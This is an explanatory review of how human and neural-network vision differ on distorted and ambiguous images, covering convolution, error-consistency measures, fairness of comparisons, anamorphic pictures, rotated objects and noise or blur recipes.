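# How Human and Machine Vision Differ on Distorted and Ambiguous Images

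## How people and neural networks recognise objects, and how the two are compared

Object recognition is the ability to tell what an image shows, such as a dog or a chair. People do it in a fraction of a second. Artificial neural networks, programs that learn the task from labelled examples, have done it well since 2012. That year, a network named AlexNet, trained on 1.2 million photographs, sorted new ones into 1,000 classes. With five guesses allowed per image, its error rate was 16.4 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent for the best program of the year before. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, put the error rate of the best later networks on the same test below 1 per cent.

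People and neural networks mostly give the same answers on clear photographs. They often disagree when a photograph is blurred, stretched or reduced to an outline, and these disagreements show which visual features each depends on. A visual feature is any measurable property of an image, such as an edge, a texture or an outline, that a person or network uses to recognise what is there.

Difficult images can be distorted or ambiguous. A distorted image is harder to recognise than the original but retains enough information to determine its subject. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so an experimenter can mark answers right or wrong. An ambiguous image can be seen in two or more ways, or seems meaningless until the viewer groups its parts correctly. A drawing that looks equally like a duck and a rabbit has no single correct label, so the experimenter has to study which animal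 a viewer reports and what makes that change. Accuracy and the measures based on it below apply directly only to distorted images.

### From pixels to class scores

A photograph enters a convolutional network as a grid of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 numbers in total. The network first compares small pieces of this grid with learned patterns of weights, called filters.

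In a greyscale image, each pixel has a brightness from 0 for black to 255 for white. A simple filter is three pixels wide and three high, with the weights −1, 0, 1 in every row. The network multiplies each pixel by the weight that covers it and adds up the results. At the edge between a dark dog and a pale wall to its right, each row of pixels might be 20, 20, 200. Each row then gives −20 + 0 + 200 = 180, for a total of 540. On bare wall, where every pixel is 200, the sum is 0. A horizontal edge also gives 0, because left and right cancel within each row. Where the wall is to the left of the dog, the sum is −540, and the network replaces negative values with zero. This filter therefore responds mainly to vertical edges with the bright side on the right.

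Convolution means repeating that sum at every position in the image. The results form a new grid, called a feature map, that shows where the pattern occurs. Because the same nine weights apply everywhere, the network can find the edge wherever the dog stands. A real first layer has many filters, whose weights are learned during training rather than chosen by engineers. A procedure called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to a wrong answer and adjusts it slightly.

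The next step is pooling, in which the network divides each feature map into small blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. A two-by-two block containing 540, 0, 120 and 60 becomes a single 540. Blocks of this size halve the map's width and height. The smaller map still shows that a block contained an edge, but not exactly where in the block it was.

A unit's receptive field is the part of the original image that can affect it. For the filter above, this is three pixels by three. Each unit in a second layer of three-by-three filters, applied to the pooled maps, has a receptive field of eight pixels by eight, and the fields keep growing with depth. Later filters also combine earlier maps, so they can respond to corners, curves or patches of fur. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) describes the usual progression, in which first-layer filters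 resemble small striped patches at particular angles, later units respond to parts of objects, and still later units respond to fuller patterns such as faces.

The last layer has one unit per class, and each unit produces a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The class with the largest number is the network's answer. The procedure doesn't specify which features the network should base its answer on, so the network can use any feature that reduces errors on the training photographs.

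A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, so distant parts of the image can interact without many layers in between. A vision-language model learns from images and text together and can answer questions about an image in words, whereas a classifier can only choose from a fixed list of labels.

### The human visual pathway

In people, light first falls on the retina, which samples the image finely at its centre, the fovea, and coarsely towards the edge, as *The importance of visual features in generic vs. specialized object recognition* describes. Signals travel through a relay in the middle of the brain, the lateral geniculate nucleus, to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back. From there they pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), and the neurons' receptive fields grow larger along the way. Neurons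 in V1 respond to local edges at particular angles, those in V4 to the curvature of boundaries, and those in IT to more complex shapes, according to *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*.

Convolutional networks resemble the visual system partly because their design derives from studies of it. In the mid-twentieth century Hubel and Wiesel found cells in the cat's V1 that respond to a bar at a particular angle and position, and others that tolerate small shifts in the bar's position. In 1980 Fukushima built both kinds into a layered computer model, the Neocognitron, which Lindsay identifies as the precursor of modern convolutional networks. In these networks, filters correspond to the first kind of cell and pooling to the second.

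The pathway is fast. *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* (Wardle and Baker, 2020) reviews recordings from which researchers could read out an object's identity less than 100 milliseconds after the image appeared. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) attributes this rapid ability, called core object recognition, to a largely feedforward cascade, in which signals mostly run one way from the eye towards IT. Standard convolutional networks also work in one direction, which is why core object recognition became the usual task for comparing them with people.

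But people move their eyes to a new point every 200 to 250 milliseconds in natural viewing, according to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, whereas a standard network receives the whole picture once, at one resolution. Signals in the brain also run backwards from later areas and sideways within them. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) recorded from IT in monkeys and found that feedforward networks predicted about half of the image-driven variation at the start of the response. The figure fell below 20 per cent between 150 and 200 milliseconds, when the objects in many of the hardest images could first be identified from the neurons' activity. Wardle and Baker report that in people the surrounding scene starts to help with degraded objects only at about 320 milliseconds,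 which suggests feedback. So feedback probably matters most for difficult images, the ones on which people and networks disagree.

### The standard experiment

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that much later work has reused. A person sits in a dark chamber with their chin on a rest. A small square appears at the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds, followed by an image for 200 milliseconds and then a patch of visual noise, called the mask, for 200 milliseconds. The person then has 1,500 milliseconds to click on one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car, chair or knife, and must guess if unsure. Random guessing would be right 6.25 per cent of the time. The team collected 82,880 trials over twelve kinds of image change, with five or six people in most experiments.

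The brief exposure leaves little time to look again. The mask is meant to cut off feedback by supplying new input before later visual areas can do much with the earlier image. It may not block all feedback, so processing under masking cannot be assumed to be purely feedforward.

The network's output also needs adjusting, because it has 1,000 labels, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds. Geirhos and colleagues assigned these labels to the 16 categories using WordNet, a database of words that records which things are kinds of other things, and ignored labels that fitted no category. In 2018 they added up the network's values within each category, but by 2020 the group was averaging them. This choice can change the answer. If a hundred dog labels each have a value of 0.003 and two elephant labels each have a value of 0.1, dog wins on the sum, 0.3 to 0.2, but elephant wins on the average,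 0.1 to 0.003.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Two observers can score equally well while using different features. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) give a clear example in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*. Each of their images contained a main line that either closed into a loop or stayed open, with shorter stray lines around it. People picked out the closed loop 88 per cent of the time, and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 99.95 per cent after training. The network's score fell almost to chance when the experimenters changed the lines' width or colour. A second network could not follow the whole contour because its receptive fields covered at most 33 by 33 pixels, but it still scored nearly 90 per cent. It relied on an unintended pattern in the images, in which a short line segment with a free end nearly always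 meant an open contour. ResNet-50 did not seem to use that cue, and what it did use remains unclear, but a high score evidently did not require tracing the loop.

A stricter comparison asks whether two observers fail on the same images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency for this purpose. Both observers classify the same images, and the experimenter notes for each image whether each was right or wrong. Observed agreement is the share of images on which both were right or both were wrong. Some agreement would arise even between unrelated observers, so the measure, written κ (kappa), subtracts it:

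κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 images right and a network gets 70 right, and they are either both right or both wrong on 70. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so κ is (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.21. Both fail on 10 images, compared with about 6 expected if their errors were independent. κ is 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same images.

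In the 2020 results, on images that combined the outline of one object with the surface texture of another, agreement in errors averaged 0.331 between pairs of people but 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. Networks of this kind rely on texture more than people do. CORnet-S, a network with recurrent (feedback-like) connections modelled on the brain, agreed no better with people, at 0.066, and agreed closely with ResNet-50, at 0.711. Adding these connections was evidently not enough to produce human errors. Geirhos and colleagues note that shared errors are necessary for a shared strategy but do not prove one, since different methods can give identical output.

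*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) examines the weaknesses of error consistency. One is that it depends on accuracy. In the example above, the network makes 30 errors and the person only 20, so even if the network also made every one of the person's errors, κ could not exceed about 0.74. An observer who is never wrong has a κ of 0 with anyone who sometimes is. Two people usually have closer accuracies than a person and a network, so human pairs can usually reach a higher κ.

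The measure is also noisy. With 400 images and a true value of 0.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between humans and machines reported in an earlier comparison of 52 networks. When Klein and colleagues resampled the data from that comparison, people still agreed with one another more than networks agreed with people, but each network's interval overlapped with its neighbour's. They advise using at least 1,000 images per observer, at a difficulty that gives about 75 per cent accuracy. Resampling addresses the noise but does not correct the mismatch in accuracy, so there is stronger evidence that the gap exists than there is for its size.

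The gap remains in networks newer than those of 2020. In the same reanalysis, the network closest to people was a vision transformer trained to match images to captions. *LAION-C* (2025), which presents a test set of distorted images for models trained on web-scale collections, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 against human answers. Its images differ from those of 2020, so comparing the two sets of values does not measure progress, but even 0.45 is far below 1.

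### Whether the comparison is fair

A poor score may reflect the test more than the observer's vision. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone borrows a distinction from linguistics and child psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported, so their clumsiness had hidden what they knew. Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same care. A test can be unfair to either of them.

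The time limit in the human tests is open to objection because a 200-millisecond flash has no equivalent in a feedforward network, which processes an image in one pass however long it stays up. The brief masked test is therefore a reasonable measure of rapid recognition but a poor measure of everything a person can see. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people also tire and cannot set aside what they already know. The 2018 experiments gave participants practice trials and breaks.

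Resolution also differs, because a network receives the whole image equally sharp, while a person sees sharply only near the centre of gaze. Geirhos and colleagues showed people images about 6.5 centimetres across from 123 centimetres away, so that little of each image fell far into peripheral vision. Researchers can instead adjust the network's input by first passing it through a model of the retina.

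Fixed label sets put networks at a disadvantage in comparisons with people. A network trained on 1,000 labels cannot report "grey bars on a swirling background" and must name the nearest class, perhaps a crossword puzzle. Firestone describes an experiment in which people had to choose from the network's own labels for such patterns, and they agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. A forced choice among 16 categories limits people and networks to the same set of answers.

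Instructions are harder to equalise for people and networks. People can be told what the task is, but an image classifier learns it only from its training set. Vision-language models do receive instructions, but *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites evidence that the incidental demands of a task can mask a model's abilities. A model may therefore answer wrongly because of the question's wording or because of the image.

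At least one well-known difference between people and networks shrank under a fairer test. Ullman and colleagues cropped and coarsened photographs until most people could no longer name the object. At the critical size, one more small reduction cut the share of people who succeeded by 0.71 on average, but machine performance on the same crops dropped by only 0.14. They concluded that human vision uses features that the machines lacked. Funke and colleagues repeated the search with crops selected by a network, and that network's drop was 0.99. The 0.99 is a fall in one network's confidence, while the 0.71 is a fall in the proportion of people who succeeded, so the two figures do not show that the network is more sensitive. Still, the sudden collapse is clearly not unique to people, although people and the network differ in which fragments are enough for recognition.

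Researchers disagree about when a test is fair enough. Firestone's example of a difference that remains under fair testing is the task of deciding whether two shapes are the same, on which nine convolutional networks had performed at or near chance. Funke and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a deeper network pretrained on photographs, on 28,000 examples per problem and obtained high accuracy. The evidence on this point favours Funke and colleagues, because the earlier failure was due to the particular small networks used and how they were trained.

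Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues raise a more general objection in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, which applies to good scores as much as bad ones. A network may predict human answers over a large mixed set of images without using human features, just as a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock without sharing any of its workings. They want controlled experiments that change one property of the image and hold the others fixed. This design also eases the fairness problem, because each observer is compared with its own score on the unaltered images. Awkward labels lower that score too, so they cannot by themselves explain why one observer's score falls much further than the other's when only the blur has changed.

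## Anamorphic images and other changes of geometry

An anamorphosis is a distorted picture whose subject looks normal only from one viewpoint, or in a particular mirror or lens. A famous example is the long grey shape that slants across the bottom of Hans Holbein's painting *The Ambassadors* (1533). The shape is hard to identify from the front, but a viewer who looks at it from one side, at a sharp angle, sees a human skull. *Figurative art, perception and hidden images in inverse perspective* describes the technique as perspective in reverse, because the artist starts from what the viewer should see and works back to what to paint.

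Holbein's skull is an oblique anamorphosis, which a viewer can undo just by changing viewpoint. In a mirror anamorphosis, the drawing lies flat around a polished cylinder or cone, and the subject appears in the reflection. Both move the parts of the picture without removing them, whereas blur destroys fine detail. So if a person or network fails to recognise a large, sharp anamorphosis from the front, the cause is the changed geometry, not missing information.

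### How far the artist has to stretch

The simplest case has a distant viewer, whose line of sight makes an angle t with the perpendicular to the picture. Looking from the side does not change the picture's apparent height. A horizontal strip of width w, however, now lies partly along the line of sight, and only the part across it, w cos t, counts towards the width the viewer sees. To cancel this, the artist divides by the same factor:

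painted width = intended width / cos t

At 40 degrees the stretch is only 1.3, and at 60 degrees it is 2. At 80 degrees, cos t is about 0.174, so the artist has to make the subject about 5.8 times as wide.

The stretch also turns every edge that is neither horizontal nor vertical. With angles measured from the direction of the stretch, the rule is:

tan (new angle) = cos t × tan (old angle)

Stretching an image for a viewer at 80 degrees reduces the tangent of a 45-degree edge from 1 to 0.174, which leaves the edge about 10 degrees from the direction of the stretch. Only edges that began within about 10 degrees of vertical remain steeper than 45 degrees. Seen from the front, nearly all the slanting contours of a skull would run close to one direction.

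These formulas fail when the viewer stands close, because one end of the picture is then much nearer to the eye than the other. The artist needs a full perspective mapping, which takes the viewing distance D into account. For a point that should appear a distance X from the centre, on the side away from the viewer, the painted distance is:

x = X / (cos t − (X/D) sin t)

For points on the near side, X is negative. When D is very large, the second term becomes negligible and the mapping reduces to the simple rule. Suppose a viewer two metres away, at 80 degrees, should see a figure 40 centimetres wide. The simple rule makes each half 1.15 metres wide, while the full mapping makes the near half 0.73 metres wide and the far half 2.66 metres. The far end must also be more than three times as tall as the near end. The simple rule is accurate to within 5 per cent for each half only if the viewer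 stands at least about 24 metres away.

A cylindrical mirror requires a different mapping. Vertical lines in the reflection correspond to spokes on the paper and horizontal lines to arcs, so the direction and amount of stretch vary across the paper.

### Why learned filters may stop responding

The edge filter in the previous section gave 540 at a sharp edge between a dark dog and a pale wall. Suppose a program stretches that photograph horizontally by a factor of 5.8, blending neighbouring pixels to fill the gaps. Brightness now rises from 20 to 200 over about 5.8 pixels instead of one, or roughly 31 per pixel. The filter compares points two pixels apart, so each of its three rows gives about 62 and the total is about 186. The edge is still there, but the response has dropped by almost two thirds.

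A filter for horizontal edges would respond to that photograph's horizontal edges as strongly as before, because the horizontal stretch does not alter vertical changes in brightness. The stretch therefore changes the balance between the filters' responses as well as their strength. A later unit that learned to detect a diagonal contour from equal responses to its horizontal and vertical components now receives mostly the horizontal response.

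Convolution copes with shifts for a reason that does not extend to stretches. A filter's response at position p is a weighted sum over nearby points:

R(p) = Σ w(u) I(p + u)

Here I is the image, u is the offset from p to each point under the filter, and w(u) is the weight at that offset. If the whole image moves by d, every offset stays the same, so the new response at p equals the old response at p − d, and the feature map moves with the image. In the stretched image, a step of one pixel to the right corresponds to a step of 1/5.8 of a pixel in the original. The filter therefore covers different points of the dog, and the network would need a stretched filter to produce a stretched copy of the old map. Rotation and shear (sliding each row sideways by an amount that depends on its height) also change the offsets.

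Real networks don't tolerate even shifts perfectly, because a small shift can move a feature from one pooling block to the next. Networks can learn to handle unfamiliar shapes if engineers include stretched or rotated copies of images in their training. Vision transformers may have the same difficulty with stretched images as convolutional networks, because the content of each patch is still stretched and only training can make the network treat it like the original.

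Stretched images can also be too wide for a network's standard input. A 224-pixel square stretched by a factor of 5.8 is about 1,290 pixels wide, so the experimenter must crop it or shrink it to a strip 224 pixels wide and 39 high. If a network fails on that strip, the cause could be lost detail as much as geometry. A person can walk closer to the picture or look along it one part at a time.

### Tolerating a distortion, undoing it and moving

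Someone can tolerate a distortion without undoing it. They may correctly name a stretched face and still see that it is stretched. Undoing the distortion would mean seeing the face in its original proportions. Moving to the right viewpoint requires neither ability, because it changes the image that reaches the eye. From the side, Holbein's skull casts roughly the same image on the retina as a normally proportioned skull.

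There is good evidence that people tolerate moderate distortions of faces. In *Transparency of Geometric Distortions in Face Identity*, Sandford, Burton and White (2013) asked observers whether faces were familiar. The first experiment compared undistorted faces with vertically and horizontally stretched ones. The second used stretched, sheared and twisted faces, seen from the front and in three-quarter view. Observers remained accurate in every condition, although the distortions affected how quickly they answered correctly.

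Many accounts of face recognition treat the spacing of the features as central, but Sandford and colleagues conclude that spacing may not be crucial for telling familiar faces from unfamiliar ones. A narrower conclusion is also possible, because observers could be using the proportions that the distortion preserves. A horizontal stretch changes the distance between the eyes relative to the length of the nose, but not relative to the width of the face. This explanation works less well for the twisted faces, where the distortion varies across the image.

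Brain recordings also suggest that face recognition tolerates stretching. *Altering second-order configurations reduces the adaptation effects on early face-sensitive event-related potential* reviews an experiment in which people saw one face picture and then another. The N250r, an electrical brain response that depends on whether a face repeats, showed the same effect whether the first picture had normal or stretched proportions. The paper cautions that this test may miss earlier stages of face processing, which could still respond to the stretching.

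People can still notice a distortion that they tolerate. In *Perception of global facial geometry is modulated through experience*, observers saw pictures of people they knew and had to distinguish the originals from versions with altered proportions. They detected larger alterations more easily.

Pictures seen at an angle are a better test of whether people undo a distortion. Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2016), in *Facing the Spectator*, used the First World War poster of Lord Kitchener, whose face seems to follow the viewer around the room. In one experiment, their largest group, 131 naive observers after screening, watched videos of a framed portrait swinging 40 degrees to either side. Across all the clips, observers reported that the frame rotated in 95 per cent of answers and that it did not deform in 83 per cent. For the ordinary flat portraits, they most often reported that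 the face both rotated with the frame and changed shape.

A second experiment measured the change. Observers saw a still picture of the portrait on a brick wall, either from the front or at a slant of 40 degrees, and adjusted the width of a simple smiley until it matched the face. By geometry, a picture slanted at 40 degrees shrinks to 77 per cent of its width. Observers set the smiley narrower than that, so the slanted face looked leaner to them than the slant alone would make it. Yet they also saw the frame as slanted, and the gaze as aimed within about 5 degrees of straight ahead. Koenderink and colleagues conclude that the visual system corrects the frame for slant but not the face. Smaller groups of art students and vision scientists showed the same pattern. But the slant existed only in the drawing, on a screen that always faced the observer, so the result may not hold in full for someone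 standing to one side of a real poster.

*Viewers perceive shape in pictures according to per-fixation perspective* (Martin, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) found that people do correct for slant near the point they are looking at. Participants in a virtual-reality headset saw a picture on a wall, at a slant of 20 degrees, that contained a red, egg-like shape. While looking at a marked point, they judged whether the shape was too wide or too narrow to be a sphere. Up to 20 degrees from the point of gaze, a shape had to be almost round on the picture surface to look round, although the slant made its image on the retina narrower. At 50 degrees from that point, a shape 0.85 times as wide as it was high looked round, so the judgement was no longer accurate.

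Several differences between the two experiments could explain why they disagree. Martin and colleagues used a simple shape and a slanted surface with depth cues for both eyes, while Koenderink and colleagues used a face and a slant that conflicted with the flat screen. The correction that Martin and colleagues measured is also small, since a slant of 20 degrees narrows a shape by only 6 per cent.

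Neither experiment tested a slant near 80 degrees, where the viewer sees 17 per cent of the painted width. Slant correction could not help a viewer in front of Holbein's painting, because the surface has no slant from there. It would hinder a viewer at the side, because perfect correction would restore the painted proportions and make the skull look stretched again. Viewers at the side do see a skull, which suggests that the correction is weak or absent at such steep angles.

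### The nearest comparisons of people and networks

No published experiment appears to have compared people and networks on true anamorphoses. Judging by the geometry and the experiments below, a network trained on ordinary photographs would probably miss the skull from the front. It is less clear whether the network would do worse than a person who had to stay in front of the painting, since people struggle to see the skull from there too.

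The closest experiment on gradually distorted shapes is *Seeing eye-to-eye* (van Dyck and Gruber, 2020), which used a whirl effect that twists the picture around its centre. The whirl bends contours and changes the direction of edges, as an anamorphosis does, but no ordinary viewpoint straightens it out, so people could only tolerate it or undo it mentally.

The task was to tell apart seven kinds of primate, such as gorillas, gibbons and ring-tailed lemurs. The 65 participants, two of whom van Dyck and Gruber later excluded, first studied 15 labelled photographs of each kind and then classified new ones at their own pace. Three convolutional networks, already trained on ordinary photographs, received further training on the same 105 images, none of which had a whirl. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, which for people is the median. Random guessing would score 14 per cent.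 In the last column, the altered images had a strong red, green or blue overlay instead of a whirl.

| | Unaltered | Whirl 50% | Whirl 150% | Whirl 250% | Colour overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.7 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 61.9 | 81.0 |
| AlexNet | 76.2 | 66.7 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 38.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.0 | 76.2 | 52.4 | 28.6 | 52.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 71.4 | 61.9 | 28.6 | 23.8 |

From unaltered images to the strongest whirl, people lost 24 percentage points and the networks lost between 43 and 52, even though the networks started lower. Each column is based on only 21 images, so one image changes a score by almost 5 points and small differences between networks mean little. In the colour results, an overlay hurt ResNet-50 more than the strongest whirl did, even though it leaves every contour in place. The networks may therefore have been failing on unfamiliar images of any kind, including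 those with altered geometry.

Van Dyck and Gruber also tested the networks without the extra training. ResNet-50 scored 81 per cent at the weakest whirl, the same as the human median. At stronger levels the networks often gave labels such as "snail" or "coil", which are reasonable descriptions of a whirl but wrong answers in a test about primates. People knew that every picture showed a primate, but these networks could not use that fact. The results in the table are stronger evidence because a large gap remained after the extra training removed this disadvantage.

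Van Dyck and Gruber connect the human advantage to feedback in the brain. Their experiment could not test this, because it did not vary the viewing time or the amount of feedback in the networks.

### Objects in unusual poses

Turning a solid object also changes the geometry of its image. If a chair tips towards the camera, its legs look shorter and the seat may hide the back. Unlike a stretch, this change cannot always be reversed by moving pixels, because some surfaces are no longer visible. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn et al., 2019) showed that strange poses of familiar objects easily fool networks, but early studies of this kind did not compare networks directly with people.

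In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered three-dimensional models of objects from 51 categories, each upright and in random rotations, without a background. Viewers had to choose between two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds. A mask of flickering coloured squares followed each of these brief displays. The viewers then saw the same pictures again with no time limit and took two seconds on average to answer.

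| Percentage correct | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |

The five vision networks included convolutional networks and transformers, and the best reached only 70.1 per cent on rotated objects. All five did well on upright objects, so the artificial look of the images does not explain their failures on rotated ones.

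The choice of images makes the gap between people and networks look larger than it would be for random poses. Ollikka and colleagues chose 45 of the 96 rotated pictures because EfficientNet, a network left out of the comparison, had misclassified them. The five networks in the comparison averaged 54 per cent on those pictures and 80 per cent on the ones that EfficientNet had classified correctly. In earlier work by Abbas and Deny, EfficientNet failed on only 14.5 per cent of random poses. If the two groups were mixed in that proportion, the networks would average roughly 76 per cent. When people had time, they scored close to 100 per cent on both groups, so a clear gap would remain.

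People were much more accurate when they had longer to look. With 110 milliseconds more in the longer of the two brief conditions, they scored almost 19 points higher on rotated objects and 8 points higher on upright ones. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people may need the time to gather more evidence from the image, for feedback within the visual system, or for exchanges with other parts of the brain. Eye movements may also help when viewing time is unlimited. The final rise, from 88.4 per cent in the longer brief condition to 98.9 per cent with unlimited time, is harder to interpret, because the two names were now on screen with the picture, the mask was gone, and the observers had seen each picture once before.

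People who saw an image for 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as the vision networks, but they made different mistakes. The networks' errors were more similar to one another's than to people's. All the networks labelled a hospital stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people got it right even at 40 milliseconds. People had trouble with a jellyfish that the networks recognised, and its outline could also fit a lampshade at a glance. Ollikka and colleagues argue from such examples that hurried people rely on overall structure and networks on details. The examples fit that explanation, but the experiment did not vary structure and detail separately.

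The Gemini result shows that a machine can match people on this test, but it is not clear how. Vision-language models received the two names with the picture and could check each name against it, whereas the pure vision networks only compared two of their existing scores. Gemini's training data may also have contained more rotated objects, or even the test objects themselves, since the three-dimensional models of them were available online. On the pictures that had fooled EfficientNet, a different prompt changed the scores slightly, lowering Gemini's from 95 to 91 per cent and raising GPT-4o's from 76 to 78.

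*Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines how much nine models' internal descriptions of an object change when the camera moves slightly. It calls a view unstable if a small movement causes an unusually large change. One kind of unstable view is the accidental viewpoint, from which an object's shape disappears, as when a framed painting is seen exactly edge-on. This is almost the opposite of an anamorphosis, which makes sense only from one special position. The other kind is a view that is rare in the training data.

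On a collection of household objects, CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, had the correct label among its first five choices for 69 per cent of stable views, 43 per cent of rare views and 3 per cent of accidental ones. The result for accidental views is weak evidence about the quality of machine vision, since nobody can recognise a painting from its edge alone. The rare views are more informative. The nine models agreed moderately about which views were accidental but hardly at all about which were rare, as one would expect if rarity depends on each model's training. Michalkiewicz and colleagues did not measure how well people recognised the same views.

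Newer models still have trouble with large changes of viewpoint. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) reports that performance generally falls as the viewpoints move further apart. DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, was usually the best model, but at the most extreme viewpoints it was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands. Such objects are probably sensitive to viewpoint because they are thin.

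A model can recognise an object from many angles without judging the geometry of the image. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) evaluated GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 51 tests, most of them from clinical batteries. The models did well at recognising objects across different three-dimensional views but poorly, compared with healthy adults, at comparing the lengths or orientations of lines. The easier tests mostly required naming and the harder ones often required comparing images, so the type of question may explain part of the difference.

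*RotBench* (2025) found a similar weakness when it asked vision-language models how far a picture had been turned. All of them could tell when a picture was upright, and most could tell when it was upside down, but all had difficulty telling a clockwise quarter turn from an anticlockwise one. Showing the models a grid of rotated copies made most of them worse, although it improved Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.15 on the quarter turns. A model may well name the dog in a rotated picture without being able to say how to undo the rotation. Models that can write and run code could rotate or squeeze the image and look again, which is closer to walking round Holbein's painting to see the skull than to recognising it from the front.

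### A source of test images

*LookingGlass* (Chang, Sancho and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that could supply images for the missing experiment. It makes anamorphic images that also make sense when viewed directly. One shows the Earth from space, and a cone-shaped mirror at its centre reveals a turtle. Another is a painting of a snowy mountain village that becomes an old man's face in a cylindrical mirror. The method builds on Visual Anagrams, a technique for making pictures that show something different when rotated or rearranged.

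The program starts with random noise and a text description for each view. A simulation of light rays first records which point of the flat picture appears at each point in the mirror. An image-generating network then predicts a finished image for each view, such as the Earth for the flat picture and the turtle for the mirror. The program maps both predictions onto the flat picture, combines them, and starts the next step from the result. After many steps, one picture fits both descriptions.

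Simple averaging leaves stripes and other faults where the mirror stretches the image strongly. Chang and colleagues therefore split each image into layers, from coarse shapes to fine detail, and combine each layer separately. When the program calculates a mirror view, it sets the level of detail to the base-2 logarithm of the local stretch. If one pixel in the mirror covers 5.8 pixels of the flat picture, the level is about 2.5, so the program samples between the versions at a quarter and an eighth of full size.

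The main advantage for an experiment is that the exact mapping between the two views is known. People and networks could first classify the mirror view, as a baseline, and then look for the same subject in the flat picture. The drop in accuracy would measure how much the geometry affects each. But the flat picture also has a direct meaning, so someone who answers "Earth" would be right too. Experimenters could avoid this by applying the same mirror mapping to ordinary photographs, which would give traditional anamorphoses with a single correct label. They would also have to check that people recognise the subject in the mirror view, because a picture that a neural network generated from the word "turtle" may be easier for other networks to recognise than for people.

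## Noise, blur and low contrast

Unlike an anamorphosis, which moves the parts of a picture but keeps their detail, noise, blur and low contrast damage the detail and leave the parts in place. Cameras produce all three in ordinary use, through poor light, bad focus or fog. Researchers can set the strength of each with a single number, so they can raise the distortion step by step and record where people and networks start to fail. In 2017 people coped with much stronger distortions than networks did. By 2021 the best networks had overtaken people on most of these tests, though not on blur, at least when people saw each image only briefly.

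### What each distortion does to an image

The recipes here are those of the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. Lowering the contrast pulls every pixel towards mid-grey:

new brightness = c × old brightness + (1 − c) / 2

At a contrast of 10 per cent (c = 0.1), black becomes 0.45 and white becomes 0.55. In principle this loses no information, because anyone who knows c can reverse the formula. But an ordinary image file stores only 256 levels of brightness, and at 1 per cent contrast the whole picture uses only three or four of them, so rounding removes many of the original differences in brightness.

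Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, so fine detail disappears. Spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles of a pattern that fit across the image, is a convenient measure of what remains. An image 224 pixels wide holds at most 112 cycles, since each cycle needs a light pixel and a dark one. At this width, a blur whose weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s pixels halves the contrast of a pattern with about 42/s cycles and weakens finer patterns more. That is 14 cycles when s is 3 and about 4 cycles when s is 10.

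Uniform noise adds a separate random number between −w and w to every pixel. The experimenter first lowers the contrast to 30 per cent to leave room for the noise. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white and leaves the rest unchanged. Eidolon distortions, which are made with a software toolbox, are a mixed case because they scramble the picture locally and so also shift contours. The results are meant to look like objects seen from the corner of the eye. The reach setting controls the strength of the scrambling, and the coherence setting controls how well small-scale structure survives when the overall structure breaks up.

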